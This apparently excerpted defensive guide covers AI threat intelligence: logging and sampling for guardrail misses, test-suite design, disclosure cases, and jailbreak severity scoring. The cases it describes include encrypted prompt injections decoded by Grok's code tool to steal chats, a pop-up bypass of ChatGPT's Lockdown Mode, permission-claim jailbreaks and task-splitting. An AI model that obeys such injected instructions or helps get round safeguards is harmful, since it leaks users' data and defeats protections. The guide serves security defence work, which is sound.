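MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme is meant to collect cases that victims would rather not publish. Organisations submit accounts of attacks on their own AI systems, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with other participants. Anonymity should encourage companies to share more, but it also makes the reports harder for outsiders to check. Two reports could describe the same attack on a shared supplier.

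### Forums and black markets

Some people trade jailbreaks, stolen AI accounts and access to uncensored models on forums, in private chat groups and on black markets. Monitoring these places can alert a company to a jailbreak before it appears in the company's own traffic. But the work requires language skills, legal advice and accounts that other members trust, so companies often pay specialists to do it. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, said in 2025 that it had contracted outside vendors for this work.

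An advert for a jailbreak is weak evidence that it works, because the seller has an incentive to exaggerate. Forums also show only some jailbreaks, since someone with a valuable one may keep it private to stop the developer from blocking it.

The same vendor can look for the company's own passwords and access keys. Axios reports that some attackers in the Talos study appeared to use stolen corporate AI accounts instead of paying for their own.

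### A company's own logs

Only a company's own logs can show which attacks reach its systems. Biasini told Axios that companies should log what AI agents do on their networks. He also recommended honeypots, which are decoy systems with no legitimate use, so any agent that tries to log in to one deserves investigation.

The attacks that Talos and others found suggest what to record:

| What to log | What it can reveal |
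| --- | --- |
| Text the model read, and where each part came from | Whether an attack arrived from the user, an email or a web page |
| The guardrail's version, score and decision | Which version missed an attack, and by how much |
| Refusals and the messages after them | A user who gets past a refusal by claiming permission |
| Changes to the assistant's memory | A jailbreak that will affect later sessions |
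| Tool calls, and the account behind them | What a successful attack did, or that someone stole an account |
| A code that links one user's sessions | An attack that someone split into small requests |

No team can read all of this, so it has to choose a sample. A good place to start is with near-misses, such as messages the guardrail almost blocked and attacks that got past it but failed because the model refused or lacked the necessary permission. The team should also read some messages at random, because an attack that the guardrail completely fails to detect won't look like a near-miss. It can add messages that software flags as unlike earlier traffic.

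Suppose the insurer's email assistant receives 100,000 emails a month. Its guardrail scores each from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.8. Reviewers read a random sample from each range of scores:

| Guardrail score | Emails | Reviewed | Attacks found | Estimated attacks in range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.8 (blocked) | 200 | 100 | 80 | 160 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 500 | 250 | 50 | 100 |
| Below 0.5 | 99,300 | 500 | 1 | 199 |

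The middle range is the best place to find examples, with 50 attacks in 250 emails. But the lowest range may contain more attacks in total because it has so many emails. The guardrail missed an estimated 299 of 459 attacks, a false negative rate of 65%.

That estimate is very uncertain. Finding one attack in 500 emails is consistent, at 95% confidence, with about 5 to 1,100 attacks in the lowest score range. Even if the other two estimates are exactly right, the false negative rate could be from 40% to 88%. Reading more low-scoring emails would narrow the 40% to 88% range, but it wouldn't reveal attacks that reviewers fail to recognise, so the true rate could be higher still.

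Privacy limits how much the insurer can keep. Customers' emails may contain medical details, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. The insurer could keep full text only for blocked and sampled emails, remove names before review, and delete the text after a few weeks. It could keep scores, guardrail versions and tool calls longer if they contain little personal information.

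These precautions make some attacks harder to investigate. Software that removes names and addresses might remove an injection hidden in an email signature. A company that deletes all text after 30 days can't search last year's emails for a technique it has just heard about, or trace one copied injection over 15 months as Talos did.

### Choosing attacks for a test suite

Attackers in these records mostly use plain language. The attackers in Talos's records claimed to have permission, and Unit 42 classed 85.2% of the jailbreak methods in its web data as social engineering, which means persuasion or false claims of authority. But research papers often concentrate on unusual attacks, such as requests in cipher or strings of characters that a computer has optimised to confuse a model. A test suite made mostly from those papers can make a guardrail look much better than it is.

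For example, a suite might contain 180 exotic attacks and 20 ordinary ones. If the guardrail stops 95% of the exotic attacks and half of the ordinary ones, it stops 181 of 200, or 90.5%. If nine in ten real attacks are ordinary, the same guardrail will stop only 54.5% of them.

The team should therefore add to its tests the methods attackers have used, including false claims of permission, claims saved in memory, and harmful tasks divided into innocent-looking steps. Some tests need to continue after a refusal. The model in the bulk-email case objected at first, so a test that ended there would have counted as a success for the defence.

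The suite also needs examples of honest users making the same claims. A security tester with written authorisation may sound just like an attacker lying about having it, and a guardrail that blocks both will have a high false positive rate. For the riskiest requests, having the application check authorisation, for example against a list of approved testers and targets, may be better than having the model judge whether someone sounds truthful.

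Exotic attacks still belong in the suite because records omit attacks that nobody noticed and underrepresent careful attackers. Google expects injections on the web to become more common and more sophisticated as AI agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work. The team can report results for ordinary and exotic attacks separately, then use its own logs to decide how much weight to give each.

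## Vendor advisories and researcher disclosures

Security researchers often find weaknesses that don't yet appear in records of attacks because no one has exploited them. Defenders who hear from these researchers early enough can fix the weaknesses before attackers use them.

### How news of a weakness travels

A researcher who finds a weakness usually reports it privately to the vendor, so the vendor can fix it before attackers learn about it. Many vendors run a bug bounty for this purpose, often through a company such as HackerOne, which handles the reports and payments. Each bounty's scope lists the products and kinds of flaw the vendor will consider. A researcher whose discovery falls outside that scope may have nobody to report it to.

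Once the vendor has a fix, it may publish an advisory, a notice of which products are affected, how serious the flaw is and what customers should do. The flaw may also get a CVE number, a public identifier that security tools can look up. The researcher often publishes a fuller account in a blog post, a conference talk or a preprint (a paper released before peer review). Some researchers hold back the details until their conference talk. Preprints often report tests of one technique against many models, which helps companies whose vendor has published nothing, but vendors may have replaced those models by the time the paper appears.

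Vendors of hosted AI services sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, notes that OpenAI issued no formal guidance to customers about a flaw it fixed in September 2026. Customers had to learn about it from the researchers or the press, so a security team that read only vendor bulletins would have missed it.

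### Which AI flaws get a CVE

Each CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a specific, publicly known flaw and has a short record describing it. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many are vendors that cover their own products. Companies download the records as a feed and compare them with the software they run.

GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, has a CVE for a prompt injection flaw. CIRCL, a computer incident response centre in Luxembourg, republishes the record, which lists three ranges of affected versions. A customer on version 17.8.1 could see that it was exposed and upgrade to 17.8.2. The record also classifies the weakness as CWE-1427, the code for software that fails to neutralise input before using it in a prompt. A team can search its feed for that code to find similar flaws in other products.

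Jailbreaks usually don't get a CVE number, because there is no faulty line of code for the vendor to correct and no version in which the problem clearly ends. CVE numbers were also designed for flaws that expose data or give an attacker control of a computer, and getting a model to write forbidden text may do neither.

The CVE Program is trying to clarify the rules. Its AI working group, formed in August 2024 according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, has drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* say the draft covers prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group thinks most problems arise in applications rather than models. The GitLab case fits that view, but companies still need another way to track weaknesses in models.

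Even a flaw that leaks data may not get a CVE. Reports on the two 2026 cases below found no CVE for either flaw, though both let an attacker steal users' conversations. A company that relied on its CVE feed would therefore have missed both. The flaws probably have no CVE because the vendors host the services, so customers have no version to check and no patch to install.

Zafran, a security vendor, argues that missing identifiers slow down fixes, because each researcher describes the same weakness differently and defenders struggle to write detections or set deadlines. ATLAS tags help by giving the technique a common name, but a company can't use them to find out which of its products are vulnerable.

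Incident databases include some cases that the feeds miss, but their details are less reliable. *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers the first of the two cases. It links the flaw directly to harm, including password theft, but the researchers had only demonstrated the attack, and their own account doesn't mention passwords. An analyst should use such an entry to find the original report, not as a substitute for it.

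Giving every jailbreak a CVE would also add work for security teams, who already have too many CVEs to read. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports a forecast of 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025.

### Encrypted instructions in Grok and Gemini

*Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), from the security company Adversa AI, describes an attack that hides instructions in encrypted text. A guardrail that only scans text can't detect the instructions, but a model with a tool for running code can decrypt them, and they then reach the model as the output of its own tool. Adversa AI thinks the model trusts them more for that reason, but it reports no test that isolates this effect. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the text's wording could matter as much as its source.

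The attack stole user data through Grok, xAI's chatbot. If a user asked Grok to summarise the attacker's web page, the attacker could obtain the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and everything they had typed in that conversation, with no click or warning. The same technique jailbroke Google's Gemini, which produced instructions for an incendiary weapon. Rony Utevsky, who developed the attack, told The Register (*Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*, 2026) that the theft doesn't work on Gemini because Gemini's code tool can't reach external websites.

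On 3 June 2026, Adversa AI privately reported the attack to xAI, both directly and through xAI's bounty programme on HackerOne. It didn't tell Google, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks.

xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and it did not answer follow-ups on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. Adversa AI published its account the next day and withheld the working attack text. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) gives the same dates but says that xAI never responded, which overlooks the acknowledgement in June.

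Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the attack succeeded against Grok in about 40% of some 20 attempts. The rest failed because of decryption errors, and Grok blocked none of them. With so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, but even the low end is a serious problem for an attack that needs only a routine request. The evidence comes mainly from Adversa AI, which sells a product that it says stops such attacks on coding agents, and the news reports mostly repeat its findings.

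### The bypass of ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's connections to the web and other services. OpenAI announced it for enterprise customers on 13 February 2026 and, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, extended it to personal accounts on 4 June. The setting is meant to stop a prompt injection from sending data out, which removes one part of Willison's dangerous combination, but it doesn't stop the injection from reaching the model. Willison (2026) infers from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect users against determined data thieves.

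Researchers at the security company Check Point bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode through a feature that previews web pages inside a chat. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that OpenAI had isolated the preview from the rest of ChatGPT but still allowed it to open pop-up windows outside the isolated area. Lockdown Mode's restrictions did not apply to those windows.

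In one version of the desktop app, an attacker could steal a chat without the victim clicking anything. The attacker could build a malicious custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that users can configure and share) that sent out the chat while the victim talked to it. In a browser, the victim first had to click inside the preview. The attacker could also disguise the pop-up as a ChatGPT update and use it to spread malware.

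Retraining the model or improving a text classifier would not have removed the permission. OpenAI removed it itself and told Check Point on 18 September. Check Point retested the attack, found that it no longer worked, and published its report on 5 November. The report described no real attacks that used the flaw, but Duggan says nobody knows for certain whether there were any.

Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, points out that previews were never on OpenAI's published list of features that Lockdown Mode restricts. Customers could have noticed the omission themselves. It wouldn't have revealed the flaw, but it would have given them a reason to ask OpenAI how Lockdown Mode treated previews.

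About a week before Check Point's report, Parameter Labs described another serious flaw in the preview, which let an attacker take over the account of someone who opened a shared chat and clicked on the preview once. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two vulnerabilities were different but affected the same component. Customers therefore could not assume that previews were safe once OpenAI had fixed one of them.

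### How long users were exposed

| | Grok | ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private report | 3 June 2026 | Date not public |
| Fix | None by 20 August | 18 September 2026 |
| Publication | 20 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| Gap before publication | 78 days after the report | 48 days after the fix |

Grok's users were exposed for at least 78 days after xAI learned of the problem. They were still exposed when the report was published, which made it available to attackers as well.

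The Lockdown Mode flaw may have lasted longer. ChatGPT gained previews in February, but Check Point doesn't say when OpenAI set the faulty permission. Enterprise customers relied on a faulty Lockdown Mode for at most 217 days, from its announcement to the fix, and personal users for at most 106 days. OpenAI fixed the flaw before anyone described it publicly.

Before publication, customers of either company could take only general precautions. The Grok attack stole what the user had typed in the same conversation, so opening web pages in a fresh chat would have limited what it could steal. ChatGPT users could have avoided shared chats and custom GPTs from strangers, but they had no particular reason to do so.

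After 20 August, a company could tell staff to stop asking Grok to read untrusted pages, or block Grok on its network. Adversa AI also recommends processing untrusted content where the model has no tools, requiring approval before an agent contacts a new address, and watching for suspicious sequences of actions. This is good advice for companies that build their own agents, but a person using Grok's website can't apply most of it.

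ChatGPT's customers had nothing left to fix by November. They might have wanted to check their logs for past thefts, but Check Point's report contained no web addresses or other traces to search for.

### Reading an advisory

Suppose an analyst at the insurer in the earlier examples reads about the Grok attack on 20 August. The insurer's email assistant uses a different company's model.

The analyst first finds out whether anyone at the insurer uses Grok. The approved software list may not include it, but staff could be using personal accounts, so network logs are a better guide. The analyst then checks whether the technique could affect the email assistant, which reads messages from strangers and can send replies. If the assistant can also run code, the report matters to the insurer even though it doesn't mention the assistant's vendor. If it can't, the analyst can record that reason and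 close the report, then reopen it if someone adds a code tool.

Next, a tester tries to reproduce the attack on a copy of the assistant that holds only invented customer data. The published account leaves out the working text, so the tester has to write a harmless equivalent. One failed attempt means little. If the attack works 40% of the time, three attempts will all fail in about 22% of cases (0.6³), but ten will all fail in fewer than 1%. Because 20 straight failures are still consistent with a success rate as high as 14%, the tester should record the number of attempts and not just write "not vulnerable".

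If the attack works, the insurer has to work out who can fix it. Only xAI can change how Grok handles decrypted text, and only the assistant's model developer can retrain its model. But the insurer controls the assistant's tools, so it could remove the code tool or require a person to approve any reply to an address that has not written in before. It should still report the result to its model vendor, whose other customers may have the same problem.

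A temporary restriction makes sense when a fix will take longer than the insurer is willing to stay exposed. Lockdown Mode is an option for staff who use ChatGPT, but an administrator needs to check what it restricts. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the mode doesn't automatically turn off every connected app in a managed workspace, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI advises administrators to enable only trusted apps and to avoid letting them write anything an attacker might be able to see. On personal accounts, a user can switch the mode off for a single chat. The insurer should give any restriction an owner and a review date, or it may stay in place long after the fix.

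The vendor may also change the model without telling anyone. Adversa AI found that its attack worked much less often on Gemini in August than in June, but it couldn't tell whether Google had updated a filter, the model or both. The insurer therefore needs to repeat the test after each known update and on a regular schedule, and record the model's version where the vendor provides one.

A lower success rate doesn't prove that an update helped. If the attack works in 8 of 20 attempts in August and 2 of 20 in September, a gap that large would arise about 6% of the time even if nothing had changed. The insurer should run more attempts before it lifts a restriction. It should also keep the test afterwards, because a later update could bring the weakness back.

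### When to publish

Publishing a weakness before the vendor fixes it informs both defenders and attackers. Adversa AI tried to favor defenders by describing its technique without publishing the working attack text. That would deter casual copycats, but a skilled attacker could probably rebuild the attack from the description.

The case for publishing after 78 days was still strong, although researchers who find flaws in conventional software often give vendors 90. xAI had ignored two reminders, so another 12 days would probably have made little difference. Publishing also gave users a specific reason to protect themselves by keeping Grok away from untrusted pages.

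Keeping a technique secret also leaves other vendors exposed. Any assistant that reads outside content and runs code might be vulnerable to encrypted instructions, and developers can't test for a technique they don't know about. Publication was the most obvious way left to tell Google, because jailbreaks were outside the scope of its programme.

Check Point waited until 48 days after OpenAI's fix to disclose the flaw. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI made the fix on its own servers, so the delay did little to protect ChatGPT's users, who didn't need time to update as customers with installed software would. During the delay, other developers with similar preview features had no warning.

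Secrecy is also less useful if other people are likely to find the same flaw. Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks* (2026) discusses an earlier ChatGPT leak through a hidden connection from the environment where it runs code. OpenAI confirmed that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It completed the fix on 20 February 2026, 38 days before Check Point Research published *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). An attacker might also find a flaw that two teams can find independently.

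Researchers could publish in two stages. An early notice would name the product, the possible harm and the feature to avoid, and the technical account would follow once the vendor fixed the flaw or a set deadline passed. In June, users could have acted on a warning not to let Grok read untrusted pages in a chat that contained private information. Attackers would have learned little from it, since they already know that web pages can carry injections. Two-stage publication works less well when the feature's name gives the flaw away, or when users can't avoid the feature.

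### Sharing between AI developers

Developers can also warn each other privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Members could use such an exchange to warn each other about a technique that affects several companies' models before it becomes public. But xAI was not a member when the Forum announced the agreement. Guardrail vendors and most companies that deploy models cannot join such an exchange, so they depend on members to fix the problem or pass on the warning.

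Other industries have information sharing and analysis centres, where competitors exchange warnings about attacks. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an equivalent for AI, the AI-ISAC, under the Department of Homeland Security. Companies can also use their own industry's centre. The insurer could use FS-ISAC, which serves financial firms, to warn other insurers with similar assistants about encrypted instructions.

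The CVE Program is also giving AI developers a larger role, though for a different purpose. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is meant for leading AI companies whose models may find software flaws faster than the existing process can handle. The pilot would let these companies assign CVE numbers to the flaws they discover. This should get more software flaws into the feeds, but it won't add the jailbreaks that the feeds leave out.

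## Scoring reports by priority and severity

A team that follows catalogues, attack records and disclosures will collect far more reports than it can study. It has to choose which to read first, before anyone knows whether the attacks work on its own systems. Once a tester has reproduced an attack, the team also has to judge how much harm it could do. A report on a much-discussed technique may be worth reading as soon as it appears, even if the technique turns out to be harmless to the company.

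Cisco has published a formula for deciding what to read first. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic drafted a severity scale for confirmed jailbreaks after its newest model went offline for 19 days because of a dispute with the US government over one jailbreak.

### How Cisco orders its reading

The software that gathers new reports for Cisco each night also removes duplicates and summarises each item, and analysts can add more by hand. As Swanda and colleagues explained in September 2025, each item then gets a priority score, P, from 0 to 5:

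P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

- **T (technique)** is the average priority of the techniques in the report, taken from the team's intelligence requirements. A technique that isn't on the list gets the lowest score.
- **M (model)** is the average priority of the affected models or applications. Leading models score higher because attackers have more to gain from them.
- **S (source)** is the credibility of whoever published the report.
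- **E (ease)** combines how susceptible models are to the attack, whether a signature could catch it, and whether data or code exists for training a classifier on it. An attack that needs only a prompt template scores higher than one that needs a lot of computing power.

The weights add up to 3, so dividing by 3 gives a weighted average.

Suppose two reports arrive on the same night. A preprint describes an easy indirect injection against a popular model, and a vendor's advisory describes a difficult attack on the same model, using a technique the team considers minor. The scores below are invented:

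| Report | T | M | S | E | Calculation | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preprint | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | (5 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 3 | 3.67 |
| Advisory | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | (2 + 2 + 5 + 0.5) / 3 | 3.17 |

The preprint comes first. If the threshold for human review were 3.5, the advisory would go straight to the archive.

When an analyst opens a report from the queue, a language model drafts an assessment of how the attack works, what harm it could do, how often it reportedly succeeds and what skills it requires. The analyst checks the draft against the original and determines whether existing defences cover the attack. The finished assessment goes into a searchable library for Cisco's security, engineering and product teams.

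### Weaknesses in the priority score

Swanda and colleagues weight source credibility as heavily as technique. They give technique full weight because they think it indicates an immediate threat better than the target or the difficulty does, but they don't explain why credibility deserves as much. They score preprints low because they haven't been peer-reviewed and some are only theoretical.

Judging a paper by where it was published is a reasonable way to filter out weak work, but many techniques appear in preprints first. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a preprint on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated way to develop jailbreaks against models whose internals the attacker can't see. Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the US think tank CNAS, credits it with starting a new era of easier jailbreak discovery. A team that judged the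 preprint by where it appeared would have marked down work from a government institute that tests leading models before release. Judging credibility by the researchers' record would avoid this.

A preprint with a credibility score of 2 loses a full point of P compared with an advisory that scores 5. If the preprint in the example had covered a slightly lower-priority technique (T = 4) that was slightly harder to use (E = 3), it would have tied with the advisory at 3.17.

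New techniques score even lower, because anything missing from the requirements gets the lowest priority. Suppose the lowest score is 1, and a preprint describes an unfamiliar but very easy attack on a top-priority model (T = 1, M = 5, S = 2, E = 5). The preprint scores 2.67, below both reports in the example. Cisco's analysts could add a temporary requirement for the technique, but they would have to notice it first. A team using this formula should read a few random archived items each week to see what it is missing.

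The paper's definitions of T and M also overlap, because T is the average priority of affected models *and* techniques, and M counts the models again. If T were the average of one model score and one technique score, the model would have a total weight of 1 and the technique only 0.5. In the example, T would then be 4.5 for the preprint and 3 for the advisory, and both reports would score 3.5. Swanda and colleagues probably meant T to cover only techniques, since they describe technique as the primary factor. Anyone who copies the formula should define T that way.

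E mixes what is easy for the attacker with what is easy for the defender. An attack gets a higher score if a signature could catch it, which makes sense for a guardrail vendor that wants to release protection quickly. But an attack that no signature can catch may be more dangerous. Swanda and colleagues say that P measures risk or severity and that they also use it to prioritise fixes. P is much better suited to deciding which reports to read first, because the team calculates it before testing anything on its own systems.

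### How one jailbreak took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of Amazon's report and, on 12 June, issued an export-control directive, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or a second model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real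 time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

CNAS's account is less favorable to Anthropic. It says the government acted after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access to the model, and that the reports came from several companies besides Amazon. Anthropic described a possible narrow jailbreak for which it had only "verbal evidence", while the administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The government's action was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

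Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It gave the same tasks to less capable models, and many of them, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, also found the vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work.

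Anthropic blamed the breach on what it calls a safety margin. Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A jailbreak can therefore get past the guardrail without producing anything dangerous. Anthropic considers every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by the end of June minor in this sense.

Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The change also made the guardrail flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce". Anthropic promised the government earlier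 access to powerful new models and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

The 99% figure covers one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations of that technique or other attacks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, verified the figure. Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

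Tom's Hardware points out that Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, because the new filter only detects the request and sends it to another model. That model, Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. If Anthropic is right that the task was harmless, the rerouting does no damage, but the fix also did little for security and mainly satisfied the government and inconvenienced programmers.

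### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic said the episode showed that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

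Four scores determine the level:

| Score | What it measures | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many targets and kinds of attack |
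| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success within a try or two |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores to find the level. The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak can't be fixed soon or if it exposes a critical new flaw in widely used software.

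Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. If a jailbreak produces 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only two are real, an attacker still needs expertise to identify those two, so the capability gain is lower. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) similarly recommends scoring the user's request and the model's answer separately, so that a dangerous request with a useless answer doesn't look as serious as one with a working answer.

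*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, like those in common tutorials, gets CJS-0.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j, to show why timing matters. If someone had used a jailbroken model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If someone did the same thing today, the level would be CJS-0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

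A CJS level can therefore go out of date, so a team that records one should also record the date and the tools it used for comparison. Discoverability can change just as quickly, and a technique that takes months to find this year may take hours next year. CNAS reports that in January 2026, red teamers spent over 1,700 hours on Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak. In April, the AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and testers were different.

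Measuring jailbreaks against existing tools makes sense because blocking a capability does little good if attackers can get it elsewhere, but it also makes each company's rating depend on its competitors' safeguards. Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse to several models. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gave a harmful answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model tested did so less than 16% of the time. If the open-weight model's answers are good enough to use, a jailbreak that gets the same answers from a closed model adds little to what attackers can already do.

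The argument is weaker when every developer can use it. Suppose attackers can jailbreak three companies' models into doing the same dangerous task. Each company could call its own jailbreak minor because attackers could use the other two models, and nobody would fix anything. An agreed scale should therefore specify whether existing tools include rival models that an attacker has to jailbreak first. It could also require developers to report a capability that several models share, even when no single jailbreak adds much.

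### Whether a scale would have kept Fable 5 online

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would have scored zero or close to it for capability gain. If both sides had already accepted the CJS scale, the government would have had to name something that Fable 5 could do and other tools could not, and both sides would have known which test to run first. Giving a handful of tasks to eight or so other models should take days at most, but Anthropic published its results 18 days after the directive.

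A scale would not have supplied the evidence, though, and the government could reasonably have questioned Anthropic's tests. They showed that weaker models could reproduce what was in Amazon's report, but not what else the same technique could have got out of Fable 5, for example against software whose flaws are much harder to find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-level models, but it doesn't explain how thoroughly it looked, give the number of attempts, or say how much help the weaker models had. Help matters because a model that someone points to the right file has an easier job than one that has to search a whole program.

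Other evidence about Fable 5's safeguards is mixed. CNAS reports that the AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic, however, said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up in its tests, while it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. FAR.AI published those results in late July, after Anthropic had changed its classifiers, so they are weaker evidence about the version the government restricted.

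The two sides would also have needed to agree on who does the scoring. Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute, and the jailbreak at the centre of the dispute looks trivial under its rules. That is a good reason to have somebody other than Anthropic apply the scale, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and he and Barton-Cooper write that these developers listen to reports but dispute their severity.

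Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it to other dangers. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert, and developers to publish how often they overrule that expert. In the longer term, they want an outside organisation to do the grading. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each serious jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry.

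Even an agreed score wouldn't determine the response. One official might think a CJS-2 jailbreak calls for a patch within a month, while another might want an immediate shutdown. CNAS lists several options between those extremes, including limiting access to users who have verified their identity. Anthropic has committed to only part of a response plan. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, it will start deploying temporary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

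An agreed scale would probably have shortened the suspension but might not have prevented it. To prevent it, the government would also have needed a trusted tester who could compare Fable 5 with other models within a day or two, and a rule for what to do with the result.

### CVSS and other scores

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives Log4Shell the maximum score of 10. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, so Log4Shell still scores 10, years after a patch came out. A jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell today gets CJS-0. Both ratings can be right, because an unpatched server is still in danger, but the model gives an attacker no new way to find the flaw.

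Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, warns against repeating the mistakes organisations made with CVSS. For years, US government agencies and many companies used CVSS scores to set deadlines for fixing flaws, even though the scores don't measure whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system matters. The newsletter cites research that found choosing flaws by CVSS alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with SSVC, a decision tree that includes these factors.

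Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can give an organisation the same protection as a CVSS-based strategy for an eighth of the work. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would be useful but hard to build, because public reports of attacks often leave out the prompts.

OWASP has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which had reached version 0.8 by the summer of 2026. It covers many kinds of weakness, including data poisoning and manipulated models, and starts with risks from agents. That makes it more relevant than CJS to most companies that deploy AI. Resilient Cyber's author thinks OWASP is the natural home for a jailbreak scale too, but he is a founding member of the AIVSS project. The founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

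0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes another score that depends mainly on how widely a jailbreak works. The formula is 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × quality of the output). In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 because it affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, and its output is 80% faithful to the request. Unlike CJS, the formula has no term for whether the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere.

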